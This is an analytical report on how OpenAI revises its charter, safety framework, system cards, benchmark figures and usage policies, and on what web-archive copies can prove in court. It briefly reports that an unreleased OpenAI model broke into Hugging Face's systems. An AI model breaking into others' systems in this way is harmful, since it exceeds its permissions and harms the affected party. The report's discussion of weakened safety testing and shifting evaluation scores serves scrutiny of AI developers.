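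The missing promise about a rival is harder to explain by age. In the Charter, OpenAI makes the promise because it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to individual agreements.

The passage in Altman's post closest to the old promise is in the section on resilience. OpenAI expects "periods" in which it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise in one way, since such a period could begin without a rival being ahead, and the problems could be social as well as technical. But it is a much weaker commitment, because Altman only describes what OpenAI expects to happen, sets no trigger,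 and does not say OpenAI would stop competing with anyone.

The old promise had loopholes too. OpenAI would decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI, and the Charter says only that the trigger "might be" the one it describes. OpenAI could probably have avoided helping a rival without breaking its word. But outsiders could ask OpenAI whether the condition had been met, which they can't do with the passage in the new post.

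In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles*, Desmarais (2026) reported under one subheading that OpenAI would "no longer step aside." This goes too far, because leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't withdraw it from an old one that is still published. A copy of the Charter from August 2026 contains the promise in full. Desmarais also described the post as an update to an existing "Our Principles" document, which, like heise online's word "rewriting," blurs the distinction between publishing a new document and changing an old one.

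The Charter's current role at OpenAI is less clear. On the Charter page, OpenAI still calls its contents "the principles we use" and says they will guide it throughout the development of AGI. The page doesn't label the Charter as historical or mention the 2026 principles. But in *OpenAI public policy agenda*, posted on June 3, 2026, OpenAI wrote that its work is "guided by five core principles" and listed Altman's five principles.

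The Charter and the newer list of principles can coexist most of the time. The hard case would be a careful competitor getting close to AGI first, and it is strange that OpenAI left this unsettled in a post where it also promised openness about changes of principle. The Charter has the better legal claim because of the conditions on the restructuring, so OpenAI can't drop its promise to a rival just by publishing a newer list that omits it.

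## Changes to safety commitments, system cards and benchmark figures

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December of that year and replaced it with version 2 on April 15, 2025. The older version is still on OpenAI's server, so readers can compare the two without a web archive. OpenAI announced the new version and described the changes in a twelve-entry appendix and, more briefly, in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both lists leave out promises that OpenAI had dropped.

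### What version 2 changed

The last column shows whether the appendix mentions each change.

| Subject | 2023 version | 2025 version | In the appendix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Yes |
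| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Partly |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | None | Yes |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions | Yes |
| When to test | Often, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | When a release has a "plausible chance" of reaching a new danger level | No |
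| Fine-tuned test versions | Required for each kind of misuse | An example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | No |
| Risks nobody has identified yet | A continual search for "unknown unknowns" | Periodic review of the categories | No |
| Outside checks on test results | Audits by independent third parties | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | No |

(Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts gains from better methods.)

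OpenAI announced the change that drew the most criticism, which allowed people to debate it in public. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the removal of persuasion from the framework a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release.

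The new release rule is a smaller change than it appears. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk," but that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities in 2023 if the safeguards were good enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi considered version 2 a step backwards overall but found no functional change in this rule. The method of checking safeguards did change. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat its danger tests on the safeguarded model and give it a second score, whereas under version 2 an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The appendix reports this change and calls the old method "flawed."

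thezvi also warned readers not to rely on the appendix as a changelog because it is incomplete. In its defense, OpenAI introduces the entries with "Key changes include," which doesn't promise a full list. The entries also include some unflattering items, such as the end of regular safety drills. And OpenAI left out at least one improvement, a promise to investigate employees' reports that the company has broken the framework. The omissions therefore look more like loose summarizing than a plan to hide every retreat. But an independent audit is a larger commitment than a safety drill, and readers learned only about the drills.

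### The tests of fine-tuned models

Steven Adler's complaint was about fine-tuned test versions of OpenAI's models. In 2023 OpenAI promised to look for the "worst known case" of each model by testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector." To assess biological weapons risk, for example, testers might train a model further in virology, without safeguards, and then measure how much it could help an attacker. OpenAI said such training may bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal.

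In version 2, OpenAI still wants to find the most an attacker could get out of a model. It promises to test at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and on a version that almost never refuses a request. But fine-tuning appears in this passage only as a parenthetical example, "doing finetuning if the weights will be released." Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can train it further.

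Under the framework, a new assessment may be required if OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune an existing model. But according to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

Adler was right that OpenAI had removed its general promise to test fine-tuned models, a third-degree edit. Goldman and Kahn were slightly too broad in writing that the framework "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models," because OpenAI still expects to fine-tune models for testing when it releases their weights. In the appendix entry closest to this change, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and says it will "consider a range of techniques," which most readers would take to mean more testing. The blog post doesn't mention fine-tuning.

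It is debatable whether the old tests were worth keeping. Most people use OpenAI's models through its services and cannot retrain them freely, so testing a retrained version may reveal a danger that they could never cause. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model, and OpenAI takes theft seriously enough to devote several pages of version 2 to security. In posts quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler wrote that people could "totally disagree" about whether the tests were necessary and that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but he wanted OpenAI to be "clearer about having backed off."

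OpenAI may not have been keeping the promise in full even before version 2. In its GPT-4.5 system card, published seven weeks earlier, OpenAI (2025) listed custom software and prompting among the methods it had used to draw out the model's abilities, and warned that further prompting or fine-tuning could reveal more than the tests had. This is only a hint, because the list may be incomplete. If OpenAI was already falling short of the promise, version 2 brought the text into line with its practice, and the old wording had been misleading for some time.

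OpenAI does not seem to have answered Adler directly. Its closest reply came when CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that April without a safety report. A spokesperson pointed to the passages in version 2 on severe harms and on releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger level, and to a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI limited some commitments to models more powerful than any then available. The spokesperson's answer explains which models OpenAI thinks it has to test, but not why both lists of changes omitted the fine-tuned versions.

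### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 18, 2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated to 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI suspected that another model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening and not only a reaction to the break-in.

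This time readers knew a change was coming before the text changed, but the rewrite was late by OpenAI's own standard. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and the post's link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement.

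In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI told reporters in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. *Path to Astra*, a blog post published two days before Astra launched, has a section on the safeguards required for Critical capabilities. OpenAI seems to have set the standard in that post, since the framework did not contain one.

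By early December 2026 OpenAI had apparently not published a new version, so it is too early to say how it will report the changes, although California law now requires large developers to justify material changes to the safety frameworks it covers. OpenAI's latest general account of its safeguards is *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 post that covers research, internal use and public release. The first thing to look for in the new version is the promise to halt development, because Astra has already tested that promise.

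### The sentences that came and went on the safety page

In spring 2026, OpenAI appeared to delete and restore statements about safety testing on its main safety page within days. The evidence comes from ConductAtlas, which calls the page "OpenAI Safety Standards," although it is really a short introduction with links to articles and system cards. ConductAtlas recorded these versions:

| Version first saved | Change that ConductAtlas logged | Sentences |
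|---|---|---|
| May 12 | (Starting point) | 11 |
| May 24 | 3 removed, 3 modified | 8 |
| May 28 | 6 added, 4 modified | 14 |
| June 2 | 3 removed, 3 modified | 11 |
| August 19 | 3 added, 4 modified | 14 |

ConductAtlas gives the last three totals, and the first two follow from them by subtraction.

The June record can be checked because ConductAtlas (2026) printed both texts. The change removed the message "Your browser does not support the video tag," which had occurred three times. ConductAtlas's summary describes the change as the removal of three sentences "about feedback mechanisms and testing procedures," but the new version still includes, word for word, the statements that OpenAI conducts internal evaluations, works with experts and uses real-world feedback.

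Web designers include that message for browsers too old to play a video, so ordinary visitors never see it. The page had three copies, each ending in a period, and the software counted them as three sentences. When they disappeared, the text around them merged and the total fell from 14 to 11. When they returned in August, ConductAtlas (2026) logged three added sentences. A similar stray message had earlier misled ConductAtlas about the page for GPT-5.5's system card.

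The May 24 record probably has the same cause. It also shows three sentences removed and three modified, and the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) contradicts itself in the same way. The summary reports that sentences on testing and feedback were removed, then lists testing and feedback among the practices the page still describes.

ConductAtlas's May 28 record shows six added sentences, but the returning video messages would account for only three. The other three were still on the page in June, so OpenAI may really have added them. ConductAtlas provides no summary of this change and shows the full comparison only to paying subscribers.

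OpenAI could have been serving two versions of the page, or the monitor could have been saving the same page at different stages of loading. The page's title changed from "Safety & responsibility | OpenAI" to plain "OpenAI" when the messages disappeared in June, and changed back when they returned in August. On May 26, ConductAtlas recorded a similar loss in the header of OpenAI's business terms, which dropped the words "Services agreement |". An editor is unlikely to have caused the same fault on unrelated pages. Someone could find the cause by requesting the safety page repeatedly within a few minutes and comparing the original code each time. If the code varied, OpenAI's server would be responsible, and if it didn't, the monitor would be.

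The series contains one real edit. OpenAI replaced all four featured articles on its safety page, including the announcement of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The new list began with the August 18 post about Astra and Hugging Face, and ConductAtlas saved the page at 00:06 UTC on August 19, when it was still the afternoon of August 18 in San Francisco. OpenAI must therefore have made the change on August 18. The new articles were all more recent, which is enough to explain the change, but the framework was still in force when OpenAI stopped featuring it.

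### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Its section on severe risks began, "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that evening that OpenAI had deleted the line saying GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model within hours of publication, for unclear reasons. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* adds that the card was public before OpenAI's live stream and launch post, and that the updated card linked from the post no longer had the line.

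The original card is on OpenAI's file server with the line intact, so the company apparently issued the corrected card as a separate file, which made the deletion easy to prove. Neither report mentions a note in the new version saying what had changed.

As Interconnects pointed out, the line was an odd description of the largest model the public had ever been able to try. OpenAI explained in the original card that the model brought no new frontier capabilities compared with its earlier reasoning models, and did worse than them on most tests for severe risks. That use of "frontier" is defensible, but it was awkward on launch day. OpenAI may have deleted the line out of embarrassment or to avoid confusion, and there is no evidence favoring either explanation.

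The "frontier" label made little difference for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI tested the model for severe risks anyway, rated it medium overall and published the results. But the label mattered in April, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who criticized companies for using technical definitions of the term as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. The deleted sentence would have helped readers understand which models OpenAI considers frontier.

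### The changing scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI revised the launch post for GPT-6 Astra several times on September 3 and 4, 2026. The best account is Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, which relies largely on Internet Archive snapshots. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time and then withdrew it. It announced the post on X at 3:32 p.m., but the link returned an error, and Fortune could not open the page until nearly 5 p.m.

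These are the figures that Forlini followed most closely. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 was then the latest model from Anthropic.

| Test and model | First snapshot, 2:23 p.m. | Later on September 3 | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2%, unchanged at 3:11 p.m. | 2% at 5:20 p.m. | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% at 5:20 p.m. | 12.2% |
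| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% at 5:17 p.m. | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's internal version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Forlini calls the 3:11 snapshot the fifth and the 5:20 snapshot the sixth, so there should be none at 5:17. One of the times may be wrong, or the 5:17 figure may come from a different copy of the page.

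The hallucination rate first changed between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m., a window that includes the moment when the post became widely visible. Most early readers therefore probably saw the flattering 2% but not the earlier 4.2%. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics also doubled in that window, from 9.8 to 19.6 percentage points, although Astra's score did not change. By the next evening the lead had fallen to 14.6 points. Fable 5.1's listed score never regained the remaining 4.8 points, so that change still favored OpenAI after the other mathematics score had returned to its original value.

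Some of the other changes helped OpenAI only slightly or not at all. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Opus 5. Doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, made Astra look like less of an advance over its predecessor. These changes make it less likely that someone at OpenAI edited the post only to make Astra look better.

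OpenAI gave Fortune three explanations for withdrawing the post. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores. The changing explanations make the last one hard to trust, although it is fairly consistent with OpenAI having raised its competitor's scores.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points," depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run, and that the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of what available models can do. OpenAI said the 11.5% ExploitBench score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini also notes that OpenAI usually takes scores for other companies' models from published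 leaderboards, so Fable 5.1's figures may have changed because someone used a different source. Noise of "a few percentage points" does not explain a drop of almost ten points well.

Whether chance could explain the difference between the hallucination rates of 4.2% and 2% depends on how many questions OpenAI asked. Suppose each answer either contains a hallucination or doesn't, and OpenAI ran the test twice with n separate questions each time. The standard error of the difference between rates p₁ and p₂, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]. With 100 questions per run, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the 2.2-point gap. With 2,000 questions, it is about 0.55 points, and chance would be a poor explanation.

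Outsiders can't do this calculation properly. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that Astra's system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test and doesn't even give the number of test items. They pointed out that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that better numbers help its marketing. People in the industry call the practice "benchmaxxing." Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. Chen said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, computing time and grading are still changing, and that companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

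Test conditions can affect a benchmark score far more than any of these edits. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, and the live post gave 99.99%, a difference of about 1.4 points. The foundation that runs the benchmark measured 99.9% when it gave Astra a particularly powerful set of tools, but 63% with its standard set. Comparing the draft with the live post would not reveal this gap of almost 37 points.

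Forlini mentions no note in the post about the revisions, only a general disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort" and footnotes on particular tests. If there was no such note, these were edits of the first degree, and readers learned OpenAI's reasons only because a reporter asked. Detection also depended partly on chance, because the Internet Archive saved the page at least five times in 48 minutes, while a monitor that checked once a day would probably have recorded only one set of scores.

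### Dated notes in system cards

OpenAI had handled a revision to a technical document better that April. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, and OpenAI states in a note in the introduction that it updated the card the next day. The update added information on safeguards for offering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro through the API, the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. This is fourth-degree disclosure, though the note would be more useful if it also named the sections that changed.

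The card also describes changes from earlier cards. OpenAI says it dropped two image tests because other tests already covered the same harms, and stopped using two others until it could fix problems with the grading. The Preparedness Framework's list of changes needed entries like these about fine-tuned models.

OpenAI is similarly open about scores that differ from those it published earlier. It warns that figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. It also recalculated its HealthBench results to correct for long answers, which tend to score higher, and published the method. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, so it loses 1,818 ÷ 500 × 1.47, or about 5.3 points, which lowers its score from 57.2 to roughly the 51.8 that OpenAI reports.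 The page gives the old score, the new score and the formula, so readers can see what OpenAI changed without using an archive.

The card reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, well below the previous model's 0.943. OpenAI left the number in the table and added a footnote saying it had found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. Readers can then decide whether to accept that explanation. OpenAI could have treated Astra's hallucination rate the same way, by including both figures in the post and a sentence on how the two test runs differed.

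The April note announced new safeguards, which is easier than admitting that a score was wrong, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have disclosed a less welcome correction. The card also contains a small error that OpenAI could still correct. The text gives the average length of GPT-5.5's HealthBench Professional answers as 3,893 characters, but the table gives 3,818, and only the table's figure fits the reported score.

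## What an archived copy can and cannot prove

An archived copy is direct evidence only of the text that a server sent at a particular moment. People who write about silent edits usually go further and claim that OpenAI changed a page, gave no notice, had a reason for the change and then behaved differently. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before it.

### Five claims in order of strength

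| Claim | Evidence needed beyond one capture | How the claim can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's server sent this text at this time | A check that the text is in the page's original code | The server may have sent other visitors a different text |
| OpenAI changed the text within this bracket | A second sound capture of the same address, in the same language and regional version | OpenAI may have made several edits, or reversed one |
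| OpenAI did not announce the change | A search of changelogs, posts, help pages, emails and in-app notices from the time | A notice may have disappeared since |
| OpenAI meant something by it | The company's explanations, internal documents, or dates that rule out other reasons | The editor may have had several reasons, or none worth mentioning |
| OpenAI's conduct changed | Contracts, tests of its products, or requests that it grants or refuses | The conduct may have changed earlier, or for another reason |

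If each of the five claims has a 90% chance of being true given that the ones above it are true, a story that makes all five has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of being entirely true.

The software company Databricks keeps two printouts of OpenAI's usage policies on its documentation site, and they show how easily a researcher can misdate a change. The older copy has "10/3/25, 4:13 PM" at the edge of each page. The date must be October 3, not March 10, because the footer lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Yet the policy is headed "Effective: October 29, 2025," and the changelog already has a past-tense entry for that date. OpenAI had therefore published the new text at least 26 days before the date in its log.

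The changelog's date is almost four weeks after this edit. The printout doesn't show the rules in force on October 3, because the new ones did not yet apply. The clause on legal and medical advice that alarmed users around the time the rules took effect was already on the page. In 2026 OpenAI dated its log entry differently, using October 21 for rules that took effect on November 20, so readers can't assume that the log's dates all mean the same thing.

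The early log entry also removes one reason for reading the date on the other printout, "11/7/25," as November 7 rather than July 11. If OpenAI logs changes in advance, an entry for October 29 can't by itself rule out July 11. A better reason is that the date on the older printout has the month first, and Databricks presumably didn't change its settings between the two printouts.

The older printout also has a notice at the top, "We've recently updated these policies," with links to a help article and the previous version of the rules. The notice is missing from the November copy. A researcher with only the November copy might conclude that OpenAI had told readers nothing beyond a vague line in the changelog, when it had also given them a link to the old text for comparison. Without also finding a copy of the help article, a researcher can't safely call any change in that revision silent,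 even the approval rule for national security uses, which the changelog entry omits.

The policy text differs by one word between the two printouts. In October, OpenAI wrote that it held people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services, and by November it had changed this to "inappropriate use." Both copies have the same effective date and changelog, so OpenAI made the edit without logging it, sometime within a 35-day period. This was a silent edit, but almost certainly someone was just fixing an awkward phrase.

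A diff would show a correction in the same way as the removal of a ban, so evidence of purpose has to come from somewhere else. For the military ban, it came from a vice president's remark about a "blanket prohibition," while later contracts provided the evidence of changed conduct.

### When there is no capture

A gap in an archive's calendar does not show that a page was offline. The Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine* gives several ordinary reasons for gaps. The crawlers may not have found the page, perhaps because no other page linked to it, or the site may have required a password or blocked automated visitors. A new capture can also take three to ten hours to appear, so someone checking on the day of an edit may not see it yet.

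Site owners can create gaps in the archived record later by asking the Internet Archive to exclude captures. Under the Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, a person or company counts as controlling a site if it held the domain name or the hosting account in the relevant period. The request specifies the addresses and dates to exclude, and the Archive's staff review it without promising a result. OpenAI could therefore ask the Archive to hide a few months of captures of a single policy page. There is no sign that it has done so, and reporters were still using captures of its site in September 2026.

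A capture in which the server returned a 404 (not found) code is better evidence that a page was missing. The Wayback Machine's calendar marks these captures in orange, but it also uses orange for captures in which the server refused the crawler's request, so telling them apart requires checking the code.

A sound capture that lacks a clause is also far better evidence that the clause was absent than no capture. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says Internet Archive's Wayback Machine A Perfectly Legitimate Source* describes how the retailer KlearGear pursued an unhappy customer for breaking a clause that banned criticism of the company. Captures of its terms showed that the clause was not yet there when the customer ordered.

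### How US courts treat archived pages

Court disputes over archived pages are mostly about the first claim in the table, that a printout accurately records what a site displayed. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. The judge need only decide that a reasonable juror could find the page genuine. The jury then decides how much weight to give it.

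Lawyers often meet this requirement with the Internet Archive's standard affidavit, a signed statement that comes with printouts of the captures. In *Affidavit of Christopher Butler*, the Archive's office manager describes the organization and the Wayback Machine from personal knowledge. Such a statement can confirm that a printout matches the Archive's records, but not that every visitor to the original site saw the same text.

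LexisNexis (2019) gives the price of an Internet Archive affidavit as $250 per request plus $20 or $30 for each address, the same as in 2013. Proving an edit takes at least two captures, so an affidavit for one policy page would cost at least $290.

The Archive also told lawyers they might not need its affidavit. It suggested they first ask the opposing side to accept the captures, or ask the judge to take judicial notice of them. It ranked the party that posted the text as the best source, followed by someone who visited the page at the time. By that ranking, the person at Databricks who printed OpenAI's policies would be a better witness than anyone at the Archive.

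Appeals courts have usually accepted captures when someone with knowledge of the archive vouched for them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (Lynch, 2018), the government used screenshots of websites that a hacker had registered for a scheme to collect money from fake clicks on advertisements. The Archive's office manager compared the screenshots with the Archive's records and explained at trial how the Archive makes and keeps captures. Judge Lynch, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this was enough to admit the screenshots. The defense had been free to cross-examine the witness, and the jury could judge the Archive's reliability for itself. The jury acquitted Gasperini of every fraud charge and convicted him only of misdemeanor computer intrusion, but it is not known how much weight it gave the screenshots.

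The same court had upheld the exclusion of Wayback Machine screenshots in 2009, in *Novak v. Tucows*. Lynch explained that the party offering them had produced no testimony about where they came from. The Seventh Circuit reached a similar result in *Specht v. Google Inc.*, a trademark dispute over the name Android. The owner of the "Android Data" mark offered archived pages from 2005. The trial judge excluded them because no affidavit described the archive's reliability, and the appeals court agreed.

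These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the main difference was whether anyone had vouched for the archive. Appeals courts also overturn trial judges on such questions only for a clear abuse of discretion, so two judges could treat similar evidence differently and both be upheld.

The parties don't need an affidavit if the judge takes judicial notice of a fact, which means accepting it without testimony. Rule 201 allows this if the accuracy of the source "cannot reasonably be questioned." A trial judge in Louisiana took judicial notice of an archived page of auction terms. The terms limited a defaulting bidder's liability to 20% of the bid, so the judge awarded the seller $35,500 out of $177,500. The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring, Incorporated* (Higginbotham, 2022). The court did not find that the capture was wrong, but nobody had testified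 to authenticate it, and the court held that a "private internet archive" does not meet the standard for judicial notice.

The bidder had also offered a printout of the terms, which the auction house's office manager had found on another company's website after the auction. Higginbotham rejected this too, because the manager did not know how that company kept its records. Someone who printed a page on the day in question can give stronger evidence, at least of what the page displayed that day.

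Many trial courts elsewhere take judicial notice of archived pages, but others refuse, so the outcome depends partly on where the case is heard. Higginbotham mentions a Texas court that refused because the Wayback Machine's terms of use disclaim any guarantee of accuracy. Live pages may be no better. Gryskiewicz warned in *Trump Admin's Agency Records Purge Tests Judicial Notice* (2026) that changes to US government websites and reports may cast doubt on the common practice of taking judicial notice of facts from them.

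The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, has accepted archived web pages as evidence that a document was public by a certain date. Judge Lourie (2026), in *Centripetal Networks, LLC v. Keysight Technologies, Inc*, upheld a finding that a product manual was available before a rival's patent claim. The evidence was an archived copy of the page that held the manual and an expert's statement that people in the field would have looked for manuals of that kind. By this test, a rule change in an OpenAI help article would be public if specialists could find the article, even if OpenAI never announced the change and most customers never heard of it.

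Patent examiners in Europe also have to watch for pages whose parts have different dates, a problem an affidavit doesn't fix. The European Patent Office's guidelines on *Internet disclosures* instruct them to check that the date they cite belongs to the content they rely on.

It also matters whether the publisher disputes a capture. Cullen and Dykman's *Can I Use Archive.org to Authenticate Electronic Evidence* quotes a ruling that accepted the Archive's affidavit partly because the site's owner had "neither denied" that the exhibit matched its website nor offered evidence against it. OpenAI could probably disprove a bad capture with its own files. After the reports on the military ban and on Astra's scores, it explained its edits rather than denying them, which confirms the edits better than any affidavit would.

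A record-keeper's certificate may still not prove who wrote the text. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a criminal case summarized by Justia, Facebook had certified copies of online chats. The Third Circuit ruled that the certificate alone did not authenticate the messages' contents, though other evidence linked the defendant to them. This seldom matters for a policy on OpenAI's own site, but it matters more for screenshots of posts that someone attributes to an OpenAI employee.

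### What makes a copy stronger

Extra copies and technical safeguards help mainly with the two claims about the text. The simplest safeguard is a copy saved before the dispute began by someone with no stake in it. For example, a research paper printed OpenAI's military ban three days before the ban disappeared.

Databricks is also a reasonable source, although it has business ties to OpenAI and presumably keeps the policies because its own customers use OpenAI's models. The weak point is the file format, because anyone with the right software can alter a PDF and the printed date depends on a computer's clock. A web archive's capture of the same wording would remove most of this doubt, because a forger would have to alter both copies. A capture from a second archive would help more, provided the publisher had not sent both archives a special version of the page.

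A published fingerprint can show whether a saved copy has changed. Suppose a researcher saves a policy page, computes the file's fingerprint with a standard method called SHA-256, and prints the fingerprint in a newspaper. Anyone who later receives the file can compute its fingerprint again. If the two match, the file has not changed since the newspaper appeared. The fingerprint has 256 bits, so the chance that a different file would match by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷. The fingerprint has to come from the saved file, because an archive's replay of a page can vary from one visit to the next.

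Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify in writing that a digital copy is accurate, usually because its digital fingerprint matches the original's, so nobody has to testify about the copying.

A trusted timestamp adds an outside party's word on the date. It works in three steps:

1. The researcher sends the file's fingerprint, but not the file, to a timestamping service.
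2. The service adds the current time and signs the fingerprint and the time together with a secret key.
3. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprint from the file and check the signature with the service's public key.

A timestamp shows that a file existed by the stated time, but not that it came from OpenAI. Someone could forge a policy page and then have it timestamped.

An archived copy is stronger evidence if a neutral party makes the capture. Page Vault, a commercial service, provides a *Standard Affidavit* in which its co-chief executive, Sappington, explains that customers supply the web addresses they want to capture, and offers to testify about the process. A campaign group such as The Midas Project could use a service like this so that its evidence would not rest on its own word. It would have to capture the page before OpenAI changed it, though, and many edits are to passages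 that nobody expected to matter.

A timestamp gives the latest date a copy could have been made, and the copy's content can give the earliest. The October printout mentions GPT-5, so nobody could have saved that page before OpenAI made the name public. If Databricks had also obtained a timestamp on October 3, that would have removed most doubts about the printout's date.

### A change that no diff could find

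OpenAI's tax returns had long stated that anyone could review its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy. When WIRED asked for them in December 2023, the company said its disclosure policy had changed and instead supplied a financial statement that left out most of its operations, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, a summary of WIRED's report.

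OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company follows industry standards and that "since 2022 that includes not publicly distributing additional internal documents." By his account, OpenAI had stopped distributing such documents at least eleven months before WIRED made its request.

The documents were of unusual interest at the time. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive, implying that he was untrustworthy. A revolt by employees and investors forced the board to take him back, and most of its members left. OODA Loop notes that the conflict-of-interest policy could have shown how much power the new board had over Altman, whose personal investments included AI startups and a company making nuclear reactors.

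OpenAI had stopped handing out the documents, but the old returns were still on file with the statement intact, so comparing texts would not have revealed the change. Even a researcher who had saved every return, with fingerprints and timestamps, would not have learned of it from them. WIRED found out by asking for the documents.

OpenAI was probably free to change its practice. Nonprofits use the tax form to describe whether and how they made these documents available during the year, but the form does not require them to make the documents available. On that reading, the statement described current practice more than it promised anything about the future, but a reader of the returns would reasonably have expected the documents to be available.

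The date of the change is also uncertain. WIRED's request shows that the practice had ended by December 2023, but OpenAI's own statement is the only evidence for the 2022 date. To set an earliest possible date, someone would have to find the last person who asked for the documents and received them.

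## What OpenAI and the law promise when a text changes

OpenAI does not appear to have a general rule for announcing changes to what it publishes. It keeps a public archive of one document and a short log for another, but the Charter page has no record of changes. The law requires OpenAI to explain changes to some safety documents, but OpenAI can loosen most of its rules for customers without telling the public.

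### The log of the usage policies

OpenAI keeps a changelog at the foot of its usage policies. It has 14 entries, nine from 2021 and 2022 and only five from the nearly four years since. Some of the early entries were precise. In the oldest, dated February 26, 2021, OpenAI said it had clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators." Others were no help to an outsider, such as the full entry for March 9, 2022: "Refactored into 'App Review'."

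The last three entries are 11, 17 and 65 words long. On January 29, 2025, OpenAI logged that it had clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws," without naming a law or a prohibition. It probably meant the European Union's AI Act. The Act's first bans took effect four days later, on February 2, and OpenAI's current policy forbids several of the same practices in similar words, including social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Customers could have guessed this from the entry only if they already knew the Act.

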